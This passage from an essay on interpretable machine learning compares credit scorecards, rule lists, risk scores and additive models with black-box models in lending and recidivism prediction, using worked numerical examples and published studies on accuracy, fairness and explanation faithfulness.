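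More capable models may give more faithful explanations, but the evidence is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, then ran them on the edited version. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues found improvement with size in some open model families but no clear trend among commercial ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studied ordinary questions, without the planted hints that many earlier tests used. It found that models trained to reason at length before answering tend to be more faithful, though not entirely.

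Researchers have also compared the reasons language models give for credit decisions with SHAP values, for example in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) and *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025). This is a useful check, but a mismatch doesn't show which is wrong, since SHAP values depend on the baseline and on how the software treats correlated features. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly and the available tests rest on different assumptions.

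A more modest use of language models is to turn SHAP values into prose. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (2026) distinguishes this from asking the language model to work out which features mattered, and recommends keeping formal methods such as SHAP as the main source of the explanation. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that fluent prose can make an unfounded reason more persuasive than the correct one. Even with accurate SHAP values for the refused applicant, a language model might write that paying off the card would lower the risk by 15 points, which is the same mistake as the subtraction.

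Leonelli thinks that language models have made Rudin's advice out of date in many fields, because a decision tree cannot replace a language model. A decision tree cannot draft a letter, but it can produce a credit score, which is a single number that lenders usually calculate from a table of features. Leonelli's own proposal also would not have the language model make the decision. The language model would extract facts from documents and put the result into words, while a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them, would do the reasoning in between. Leonelli describes the step from text to variables as unsolved. In lending, that step would at least produce a list of facts that the applicant could read and correct.

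## How interpretable models are built

The main interpretable models for tabular data are scorecards, rule lists and decision trees, short whole-number scores, and additive models. They differ in what the builder restricts and how hard it is to find the best model within those restrictions.

### Credit scorecards

A lender building a scorecard first decides what counts as a default, often a payment at least 90 days late within a fixed period. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) describes the usual next steps. Staff reduce hundreds of candidate features to a shortlist, partly by judgement, and divide each remaining feature into ranges called bins. Missing values typically get their own bin. By convention, each bin holds at least 5% of the accounts and includes both defaulters and good payers.

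The builder then calculates a number for each bin, called its weight of evidence. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) defines it as follows, using natural logarithms:

weight of evidence = log(share of all good payers in the bin / share of all defaulters in the bin)

A bin with 20% of the good payers and 20% of the defaulters has a weight of zero, because being in it reveals nothing about risk. This invented example has 9,000 good payers and 1,000 defaulters:

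| Late payments | Good payers | Defaulters | Default rate | Weight of evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,300 | 400 | 6% | 0.56 | +16 |
| One | 1,800 | 300 | 14% | −0.41 | −12 |
| Two or more | 900 | 300 | 25% | −1.10 | −32 |

The weight falls steadily as late payments increase. Builders usually insist on this monotonicity, and they may drop a feature whose weights rise and fall across bins. No regulation requires monotonicity, but a lender would struggle to explain to an applicant why a third late payment had improved their score.

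Next, the builder replaces each person's features with their weights of evidence and fits a logistic regression, which multiplies each weight by a coefficient. If late payments were the only feature, the coefficient would be exactly 1. When several features carry some of the same information, their coefficients are usually smaller.

The last step turns the results into points. The lender chooses how many points should double the odds of repayment. If it chooses 20, one unit on the logarithmic scale is worth 20 / log 2, or about 28.9 points. The last column of the table uses this conversion with a multiplier of 1. The final score is a starting number plus one entry for each feature, so it is easy to add up by hand, as *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out.

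### The refused applicant in log-odds

Logistic regression adds up the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of an applicant whose card information raises the risk of default from 10% to 20%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the information adds log 2.25, or 0.81, to the log-odds.

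The same calculation works for the loan example. The first three lines of this table come from the first three rows of the black box, and the fourth is whatever it takes to reach 35% for someone with both marks:

| Term | Log-odds of default | Scorecard points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither mark (starting value) | −2.944 | 0 |
| Late payment | +0.747 | −22 |
| High card balance | +0.747 | −22 |
| Both together | +0.831 | −24 |

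Without the pair term in the last line, the refused applicant's log-odds are −2.944 + 0.747 + 0.747 = −1.450. This is the 19% risk calculated earlier, which is low enough for approval. The pair term raises the log-odds to −0.619, a 35% risk, so the lender refuses. In points, the 20% cut-off is 45 below the starting value. The two single marks deduct 44 points, and the pair term brings the total deduction to 68.

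The model is still short enough to read at a glance, but the effect of a late payment now depends on the borrower's balance. A late payment lowers the score by 22 points if the balance is low and by 46 if it is high, so a reader who stops at the second line will get the high-balance case wrong.

The 19% comes from matching the first three rows exactly. If the four kinds of applicant were equally common, a logistic regression trained on all of them without a pair term would give risks of about 3%, 12%, 12% and 33%. The lender would then refuse the applicant after all, but all four risks would have small errors that adding the pair term removes.

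### Rule lists and trees

The three-rule list from Broward County, which uses only age, sex and previous offences, came from a program called CORELS. Its rules apply in order, and anyone who matches none of them gets a default prediction of no arrest, which doesn't count as a rule. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe how the program chooses a list. It minimises

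share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. In their main analysis of the Broward County data, Angelino and colleagues had about 122 candidate conditions, each combining at most two facts. These can form about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and 25 billion lists of five, so trying every list quickly becomes impractical.

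CORELS avoids checking most rule lists because the first rule that applies to a person settles the prediction, so later rules can't undo its mistakes. No longer list with the same beginning can therefore score lower than the mistakes made so far plus the penalty for the rules so far. For example, with λ at 0.01, the best complete list so far might have three rules and misclassify 33% of people, for a total of 0.36. If two other rules have already misclassified 35% of people, no list that begins with them can score below 0.37, and CORELS discards them all. It also discards any rule that decides the prediction for less than a share λ of the people, and keeps only the best order of any set of rules. When no candidates remain, the best list it has found is provably the best possible.

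Proving that a list is the best one can take much longer than finding it. On data about police stops in New York, with λ at 0.01, Angelino and colleagues report that CORELS found the best list in about 0.008 seconds but ran for 70 seconds in total. With λ at 0.0025, which allows longer lists, it ran for about 27 minutes.

The proof also applies only to the training data and the candidate conditions. When Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS on ten overlapping subsets of the Broward County data, using slightly different age groups, most of the lists had three rules, but some had a fourth for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three previous offences. A 24-year-old with two previous offences would get a different prediction depending on the subset. A court could read either list but could not tell from it that another subset would have changed the prediction.

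This objective does not suit every lender. CORELS counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it predicts the more common outcome for each group. In the loan example, even people with both marks repay 65% of the time. Predicting that everyone will repay makes the fewest mistakes, so CORELS would return a list with no rules and approve the applicant. To match the 20% cut-off, it would have to count each missed default as four mistakes. Angelino and colleagues say that CORELS could weight mistakes differently, but they don't try it.

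Decision trees are harder to optimise than rule lists, because there are far more possible trees of a given depth. Standard programs are greedy, meaning they choose the best first question, then the best next one, and never revise earlier choices, so they can miss two questions that are useful only in combination. Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

*Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) presents SPLIT, a program that considers every combination of questions near the top of the tree and chooses greedily below a set depth, since greedy choices do less harm near the ends of the branches. This makes the search much smaller but no longer guarantees the best possible tree. That seems a good trade for most lenders, who need a short and accurate tree more than a proof that no other tree is slightly better.

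### Whole-number scores

Courts and hospitals often use scores with only a few small numbers, so that people can add them up without a calculator. A common way to build one is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights. Rounding the log-odds in the loan example gives a starting value of −3 and one point for each of the other three terms, with more points now meaning more risk. Someone with both marks scores 0, which means a risk of 50% instead of 35%. Dropping the pair term would give −1, or 27%. This is closer to 35% and makes the score one line shorter, but rounding each number separately can't produce it.

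RiskSLIM searches the whole numbers directly. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, set it to minimise

(1/*n*) Σ log(1 + exp(−*yᵢsᵢ*)) + *C* × number of features used

Here *n* is the number of past cases, *sᵢ* is the total score of person *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if that person defaulted (or reoffended) and −1 if not. The first part is the error measure from logistic regression, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. The points must be whole numbers in a small range, such as −5 to 5. When *C* is small, the best solution to the loan example is the shorter score above, with one point for each mark and no pair term.

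Builders can add their own conditions, for instance that the score uses at most three age thresholds or never includes one feature without another. If the best score that meets them still predicts badly, the proof of optimality shows that the conditions are too strict and that a longer search won't help.

The error measure is shaped like a bowl, and RiskSLIM approximates it from below with flat planes that are quick to calculate. The planes give a lower limit on the best possible result, and the best score found so far gives an upper limit. The program adds planes until the two limits meet. Older methods of this kind had to solve a complete whole-number problem after adding each plane, and each problem was harder than the last. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 cases and 20 features, the older method stalled on its 86th round and still had a poor score after six hours. Ustun and Rudin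 instead add planes during a single search, which found a good score in 9 minutes and the best one in just under four hours.

Adding features can increase the running time much more than adding cases does. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large example. A court can expect to get a five-line score from twenty features, but a lender with several hundred features would probably have to shorten the list first.

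### Additive models

A scorecard treats everyone in a bin alike and then jumps at the boundary. An additive model can use a finely graded curve for each feature instead. The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine, which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced with a software package of the same name. For lending, the model has the form

log-odds of default = β₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

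where β₀ is a starting value, each *fⱼ* is the curve for one feature, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a term for a pair of features.

Training starts with a small decision tree that can use only the first feature. The program adds a fraction of that tree's output to the model, then uses only the second feature to fit another small tree to the remaining error. It cycles through all the features many times, in steps so small that the order of the features hardly matters.

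The resulting model contains many trees, like any boosted model, but people can still read it. Every tree for income depends only on income, so the software can add those trees into one curve and store it as a table. This isn't possible in an ordinary boosted-tree model, because a single tree can mix several features.

The program then ranks the possible pairs of features and adds terms for the most useful ones. The default is ten pairs, according to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023). In the loan example, the program could find the pair of marks without anyone suspecting it first. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) write that the software also trains several such models on different samples of the data and averages their curves to make them more stable.

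The curves can still wobble, so predicted risk might dip at seven late payments only because few people in the data had seven. A builder can prevent this with a monotonicity constraint, which stops the curve from falling. One simple method averages neighbouring values that are in the wrong order, so risks of 20% at six late payments and 16% at seven become 18% at both, if the two groups are the same size. The constraint makes sense for late payments but not for age, where the builder may not know which way the curve should go. It also needs to cover pair terms, because a pair term can slope the other way and reverse the effect for some applicants.

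### Hybrid models and who gets the readable part

A hybrid model handles some cases with readable rules and passes the rest to a black box. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, show an example that predicts reoffending:

1. If the person is 30 or older with no previous crimes, predict no.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 24 to 30 with more than five previous crimes, predict yes.
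3. Otherwise, if the person is 30 or older with one to three previous crimes, predict no.
4. Otherwise, use a random forest (a black box that combines many decision trees).

When a model uses rules for easy cases and a random forest for the rest, whole groups may rarely get a readable decision. For example, of two people with clean records, the 35-year-old gets a one-line reason, while the random forest decides the 22-year-old's case.

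To find out how common this is, Jabbar Zare and colleagues trained thousands of hybrid models with four methods, using the Broward County data and two datasets from US population surveys. They compared how often the rules covered people of different ages, sexes and races. In several cases the gap between groups was close to 100 percentage points. The gaps were usually largest when the rules handled between a quarter and three quarters of all cases, which is where a hybrid makes most use of both parts. With one of the methods, African-American defendants were generally less likely than others to be covered by the readable rules.

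The treatment of individuals could also be arbitrary, because in the same middle range, models with almost equal accuracy often disagreed about whether a particular person belonged with the rules or the black box. Limiting the gap between groups to five percentage points during training reduced it on new cases too, with little effect on accuracy and only a few extra rules, but it didn't make the treatment of individuals less arbitrary. None of the data came from lenders, but the drawbacks of the limit are small enough that a lender with a hybrid model ought to try it.

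Another kind of hybrid keeps a scorecard for everyone and adds a correction from boosted trees. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, measure how readable each prediction is by dividing the scorecard's probability by the sum of that probability and the size of the correction. They class predictions that score below 0.7 as driven by the opaque correction. In survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, rural people received such predictions 18 percentage points more often than urban people, and people with at most primary education received them 32 points more often than those with more schooling. The rates for men and women were almost the same.

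These figures come from a model that predicted who had a bank account, not who would default. The measure probably creates part of the gap, because a correction of 5 percentage points leaves a readable share of 94% when the scorecard's probability is 80%, but only 67% when it is 10%. People who are unlikely to have an account therefore tend to count as opaque cases even if their corrections are no larger. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours high probabilities and suggest calculating it in log-odds instead.

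### Images and documents

For photographs, networks such as ProtoPNet compare parts of the image, like a bird's throat, with stored examples. A short list of features makes no sense here because each feature would be a single pixel. Rudin explains that the network multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results, so the comparisons are part of its computation and not a post-hoc explanation.

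They are only partly readable, though, because the network also learns how to measure similarity. A user can see that two throats match but not whether the match depends on colour, shape or lighting. A scorecard built on unreadable features has the same weakness.

Leonelli's proposal to pair a language model with a Bayesian network has a similar weakness, because the language model extracts the facts. But an applicant can check an extracted income of $30,000 against the payslip.

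### Overlapping features and too many curves

A lender might include both the balance on a credit card and the share of the credit limit in use as features in a model. The two rise and fall together, so the model can put most of the weight on either one, or divide it between them, and make nearly the same predictions. The points a scorecard assigns to each feature are then partly arbitrary. Scorecard builders check for this with the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − *R*²), where *R*² measures how well the other features predict a given feature. If *R*² is 0.9, the factor is 10, and the builder would probably drop the feature.

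Explainable boosting machines reduce the problem by fitting the features in turn, but different settings can still change how important each feature appears. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained one to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and sex was its fourth most important feature. They then chose new settings that also penalised differences between the predictions for men and women. Sex dropped to tenth, while accuracy hardly changed. Each ranking is correct for its own model, so neither establishes how much sex matters to income.

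An explainable boosting machine can also have too many curves to study easily, because it has at least one term for every feature, whereas ordinary boosted trees can leave out useless ones. With 200 features and the default settings, an auditor would have to study 200 curves and ten pair terms. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* explores ways to reduce the number of terms. An applicant has less to study than the auditor, because a single decision uses only one value from each curve, and most of those values may be close to zero.

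### Readable models are not causal models

Readers can easily mistake an interpretable model's points for advice. Angelino and colleagues warn that their rule lists cannot be used to make policy, partly because the lists are not causal. In the example where card information adds 0.81 to the log-odds, that figure is the difference between the risk assessments before and after the lender sees the information. It doesn't predict what would happen if the applicant paid off the card.

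In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) explains that changing one input and leaving the rest alone can give a wrong answer, because any features the input affects will change too. An applicant who pays off a card with a new personal loan has a lower card balance, but also a new account and the same total debt. The loan scorecard would add 46 points for the lower balance, while a fuller model might subtract some of them for the new account, and the person's real chance of repaying may not have changed.

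Zapata Gonzalez proposes drawing a diagram of which features cause which, fitting a readable model for each feature that has causes in the diagram, and passing any change through these models in order. The diagram shows the assumptions, so a loan officer could object to a particular arrow. But nobody can confirm in practice that such a diagram is exactly right, as Zapata Gonzalez accepts.

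## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Rudin's first premise is that for most high-stakes decisions, an interpretable model can be as accurate as the best black box. Many people believe that models lose accuracy as they become easier to interpret. Rudin points out that a well-known chart of this trade-off, from an announcement by the US defence research agency DARPA, has no units on its axes and isn't based on data.

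People who say there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may mean that it always exists, that it usually exists, or that it exists in a particular lender's data. A single dataset where an interpretable model does as well as any black box refutes the first claim. Testing the second requires comparing models on many datasets. Even after such comparisons, a lender still has to test both kinds of model on its own records to learn how much accuracy it would lose. Rudin's premise is that there is usually no trade-off, but the proposed ban on black boxes depends on whether there is one in the case at hand.

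A more flexible class of models can fit the training data at least as well as any simpler class it includes. Large decision trees, for example, can reproduce any three-rule list. But the best-fitting large tree may still do worse on new cases than the best short list, because it has also fitted chance patterns in the sample. Useful comparisons of accuracy therefore use cases that weren't in the training data.

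### The Rashomon argument

Rudin's explanation of why accurate readable models might be common relies on the Rashomon set: all models in a given class whose error is within a chosen margin of the best one. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set as

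R(*F*, θ) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ }

Here *F* is the class of models, *L*(*f*) is the error of model *f* on the training data, *f*\* is the model in *F* with the lowest error, and θ is the margin. If the best model misclassifies 30% of defendants and the margin is five percentage points, every model that misclassifies at most 35% belongs to the set. The argument is that when the set contains many different models, at least one is probably readable.

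The simplest version treats readable models as a random sample of all models. If 1% of all models are in the Rashomon set, a sample of 500 has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% are, the chance drops to 39%. Semenova and colleagues admit that this is artificial, since nobody chooses readable models at random. Their measurements also rule it out as an explanation, because even the large Rashomon sets in their experiments made up only about 10⁻³⁷ percent of the decision trees they considered. A random sample would need about 10³⁹ trees to include a good one.

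Their main theorem relies on two conditions instead of luck. Every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model within distance δ. The error must also be smooth, so that two models at distance δ differ in error by at most *K*δ, for some fixed *K*. Suppose *K* is 1, δ is 0.02 and the margin is 0.05. The best black box then has a simple neighbour whose error is at most 0.02 higher, which is within the margin. A larger Rashomon set has room for more models that are far apart, each with its own simple neighbour, so it contains more simple models.

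The argument fails if the simple models are all bunched in a part of the class where no model is accurate. It depends mostly on the condition that rules this out, because if a simple model is known to lie close to the best black box, there is already good reason to expect it to do nearly as well.

The theorem's guarantee can also fail if the error isn't smooth. A lender with a 20% cut-off for default risk approves an applicant at 19.9% and refuses one at 20.1%, so a tiny change in the model can reverse a decision. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee anything about the number of wrong decisions, which is what the lender and its applicants care about most.

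Finally, a function that is "simple" in the theorem's sense may not be readable. Semenova and colleagues list results on how well simple functions, including those made of constant pieces, such as decision trees, approximate complicated ones. In one result, halving the guaranteed error with *d* features takes 2ᵈ times as many pieces. With ten features, that is 1,024 times as many, which would make the tree too large for anyone to read.

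Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, so they also tested five methods on 38 public datasets: logistic regression, single decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines (which can draw curved boundaries between classes). They estimated the size of each Rashomon set by sampling decision trees, with a margin of five percentage points. Whenever the set was large, all five methods performed within about five points of each other. When it was small, their performance was sometimes similar and sometimes very different.

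This suggests an easy check, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* also describes. A builder runs several standard methods and, if they perform alike, looks for a readable model. If logistic regression did well, the builder already has a fairly readable model, so the check is most useful for deciding whether to spend time on a shorter one, such as a whole-number score.

Five points is a wide margin for lending, though. If 6% of borrowers default, a model that approves everyone is useless but wrong only 6% of the time. That is within five points of any model with an error rate of 1% or more, so it would probably belong to the Rashomon set.

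### What simplification costs

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that simplifying a model reduces both efficiency and equity. In the paper, each applicant has a set of features and belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. The true chance of repaying depends only on the features, but favourable features are rarer in the disadvantaged group. A simple model groups applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the others, as a short decision tree does, and assigns everyone in a cell that cell's average chance of repaying. The lender then approves applicants in order of these averages, highest first. Efficiency is the average chance of repaying among approved applicants, and equity is the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group.

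The theorem states that for every such simple model, there is a more complicated one that is at least as good on both measures, however many people the lender approves, and better on both for at least one approval rate. This invented example has 200 applicants, none of whom has a late payment:

| Card balance | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 people | 40 people | 95% |
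| High | 20 people | 60 people | 90% |

If the lender's model ignores card balances, it gives all 200 people the average repayment chance of 93%. A lender with money for 40 loans has to choose among them at random, so it can expect 93% to repay and half the loans to go to the disadvantaged group. A more complicated model could rank the 40 disadvantaged people with low balances first. Then 95% would repay, and all the loans would go to the disadvantaged group.

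But this better model uses group membership. If the lender adds only card balances to the model, 120 people tie for first place, and a third of them are disadvantaged. Repayment rises to 95%, but the disadvantaged group's share of the loans falls from a half to a third. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow models to use group membership partly because the groups may reflect something lawful to use, such as living in a poorer area. Where the law forbids using group membership, the theorem doesn't show that the lender could lawfully use a better model.

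Their other main result is that simplifying a model can create an incentive to discriminate. When the model includes card balances, knowing an applicant's group adds no information. Without them, group becomes informative because the advantaged applicants average 94% and the disadvantaged ones 92%, so a lender that cares only about repayment would want to rank people by group.

Both results assume that the true chance of repaying is known for every combination of features, and that no two combinations have the same chance. They also assume that the advantaged group's over-representation grows steadily as the features become more favourable. A real lender has to estimate these chances from limited records, and a complicated model may estimate them badly. The theorem doesn't determine the size of the loss, which could be trivial. It also applies to some models that aren't readable, such as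 a neural network that leaves out a relevant fact and so treats different people alike. An additive model that gives every combination of features its own score doesn't group people this way, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Predicting rearrest

The evidence for equal accuracy is strongest in criminal justice. Rudin reports that, on the Broward County data, the three-rule list from CORELS has false positive and false negative rates similar to those of COMPAS. This is a weaker test than it appears, because experts designed COMPAS from surveys and their own knowledge, not with a standard machine-learning method. The result shows that a court doesn't need to buy COMPAS, but a better black box might still be more accurate than both.

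In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with people with no training in criminal justice. The researchers described 1,000 Broward County defendants in a few lines each, using seven facts such as age and previous offences, and asked 400 people online to predict who would be arrested again within two years. Twenty people judged each defendant, and their majority verdict was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A logistic regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions also reached 67%. A support vector machine with all seven facts did no better. This result is more relevant to Rudin's premise, because a support vector machine can find patterns that logistic regression can't.

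Rudin cites two further comparisons in which standard machine learning and interpretable models predicted reoffending with about equal accuracy, even when the researchers changed the definition of reoffending or the type of crime. The most likely reason is that, beyond age and past offences, the records contain little information about who will be arrested again, so using a more complicated model doesn't improve the predictions much.

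### Comparisons in credit

In 2018 FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. The organisers hadn't expected anyone to be able to build an interpretable model for the task, but an additive model that Rudin helped to build won the competition's FICO Recognition Prize. According to Rudin, interpretable models predicted as well as the black boxes on FICO's data. That result is enough to refute the claim that there is always a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but it comes from only one dataset.

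In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned each model, for a total of about 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls this strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. But additive models could still do worse on some datasets.

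The black boxes have also improved. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. A lender gives the model a table of past borrowers together with the new applicants, and the model predicts the applicants' outcomes without first being trained on the lender's records. Each prediction therefore depends on the past borrowers as well as the network's weights, which makes it very hard to follow.

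*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Two foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the highest average AUCs, at 0.764 and 0.760. The best conventional method was CatBoost, a kind of gradient boosting, at 0.750. TabPFN-3's lead was small but fairly consistent. It came first in 25 of the 70 test rounds (five per dataset), compared with four for CatBoost. The foundation models gained most when there were few records or few defaults, so they may be especially attractive to new lenders.

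These results don't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by choosing the best readable model, because the 33 methods include logistic regression but not explainable boosting machines or optimised scorecards. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* criticises broad comparisons for often leaving out recent interpretable models like these.

### A lender with a trade-off

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) found a much larger gap. The study used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2% over 12 months. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network had 0.792.

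*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The logistic regression achieved only 80% of the neural network's predictive power, measured by how far each model's AUC is above 0.5.

Alcarva compared logistic regression only with gradient boosting and neural networks, so the study doesn't show whether a better interpretable model would have closed the gap. The logistic regression itself may also have been poor. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), was 0.162, and lower is better. If the test cases had the same default rate, predicting a risk of 15.2% for everyone would have scored 0.152 × 0.848, or about 0.129, which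 is better than the model's score. The model may have done worse because of how training handled the rarity of defaults. This needn't affect the AUC, but it is a reason to doubt that the logistic regression shows how well the best interpretable model would perform.

The study also measured fairness by dividing a disadvantaged group's approval rate by that of other applicants. The ratio was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the neural network, so the more accurate model was less equal, as in the invented example when the lender added card balances. Alcarva then used adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that its outputs reveal as little as possible about an applicant's group. The resulting model had an AUC of 0.765 and a ratio of 0.84, both better than those of the uncorrected logistic regression. That is consistent with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, but a better test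 would apply similar corrections to a good interpretable model.

### From AUC to loans and losses

An AUC gap of 0.058 is hard to picture, but a lender can convert it into loans with a few assumptions. Suppose the scores of defaulters and of good payers follow two bell curves with the same spread, whose centres are *d* standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. An AUC of 0.734 means that *d* is 0.88, and an AUC of 0.792 means that it is 1.15. Suppose also that 1,520 of 10,000 applicants would default, and that the lender approves the 8,000 with the lowest predicted risk. It earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default, the same ratio as in the earlier example. The middle row is a hypothetical interpretable model that closes half the gap:

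| Model | AUC | Defaults among 8,000 loans | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 838 | $3.81 million |
| Better interpretable model | 0.763 | 779 | $4.11 million |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 715 | $4.43 million |

By using the neural network instead of logistic regression, the lender avoids 123 defaults and makes 123 more loans to people who repay, which raises its profit by about $615,000. Those 123 borrowers also benefit, since the lender would have refused them if it had used logistic regression. A better interpretable model would recover almost half of the added profit.

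By the same calculation, TabPFN-3's AUC lead of 0.014 over CatBoost would prevent about 30 defaults and be worth around $150,000. For a bank with a million applications a year, that comes to about $15 million, so a bank may reasonably care about a difference this small.

Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, and a higher AUC is worth less if the improvement is mostly among people the lender would refuse anyway. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of loans, whereas a lender with a fixed cut-off needs accurate probabilities. In Baesens and colleagues' tests, the leading foundation models also had the most accurate probabilities overall, but they tended to underestimate the average default rate. TabPFN-3 did so in every dataset, by 1.4 percentage points on average. For logistic regression, the average difference was less than 0.1 points, though overestimates and underestimates can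 cancel out in that average. A lender using TabPFN-3 with a 20% cut-off would tend to approve some people whose real risk was above 20%, unless it corrected the probabilities first.

### Where the premise holds

Rudin claims equal accuracy mainly for structured data with meaningful features. Zapata Gonzalez similarly says that a trade-off isn't inevitable for tables, and contrasts them with images and ordinary language. But some credit models now use data that doesn't start out as a table of features. Baesens and colleagues cite work on text, social media posts and networks of connected borrowers, and say that deep learning has given excellent results on text and networks. They add that new data sources may help lenders assess people with little credit history.

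If a neural network that reads bank transactions beats a scorecard that doesn't, this shows that the transactions are informative, but not that the lender needs a black box. To find out whether it does, the lender should give the scorecard facts from the same transactions, such as the number of months in which the account ran out of money. The network may still be more accurate if it uses patterns that nobody has thought to turn into features.

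The premise that interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes is well supported for predicting rearrest from age and criminal records. A court that wants to use a black box for this should have to show what it gains. For credit records in tables, it is safer to say that interpretable models are nearly as accurate. The gap between logistic regression and the best black box ranges from nothing in FICO's competition to 0.15 in the 2025 comparison of default models described at the beginning. Nobody has shown how much of that gap the best additive models would close on lenders' own data. The premise is mostly untested for text and raw transactions.

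A lender therefore can't assume that interpretable models are less accurate, or that they aren't. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with simple models and moving gradually to more complex ones, with additive models in between, and measuring the gain at each step. For a lender, the most useful measure would be the number of defaults and wrongly refused applicants at the approval rate it plans to use.

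## Whether people decide better with a transparent model

Testing a model on past records doesn't show how well people will decide with its help, because a loan officer or judge can ignore a good prediction or follow a bad one. According to Rudin's third premise, people can find mistakes in a readable model and its inputs, and can allow for facts the model lacks. If so, a readable model could lead to better decisions than a black box with a slightly higher AUC.

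### The asthma rule

The best-known support for this premise is the pneumonia model in which asthma appeared to protect patients. In the mid-1990s, a US project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the asthma pattern was found in another model, a set of readable rules. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account from inside the project, reports that the team took the rule to its doctors, who thought it probably reflected the intensive treatment that patients with asthma received.

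The team could have corrected the neural networks, for instance by removing the asthma feature. But as Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. They might have rated pregnant women as low-risk for the same reason. The team chose the less accurate logistic regression instead because anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

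Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. Researchers on the original project had readable models but had not noticed the lung disease and chest pain patterns, so a readable model does not guarantee that people will find its faults.

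A partial dependence plot would probably have revealed the asthma problem in a neural network too. But a developer can check all of the additive model, which has only 46 curves and 10 pair terms, whereas a neural network can use any of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, as well as larger combinations. Larger additive models are harder to check. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, too many for experts to examine carefully, and they suggest sorting the terms of such models by importance. A dangerous term that affects few patients could be far down the list.

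Correcting a fault also takes knowledge from outside the data. The asthma pattern was real in these records, so removing the asthma term would probably make the model look slightly worse on test cases.

### Experiments with apartment prices

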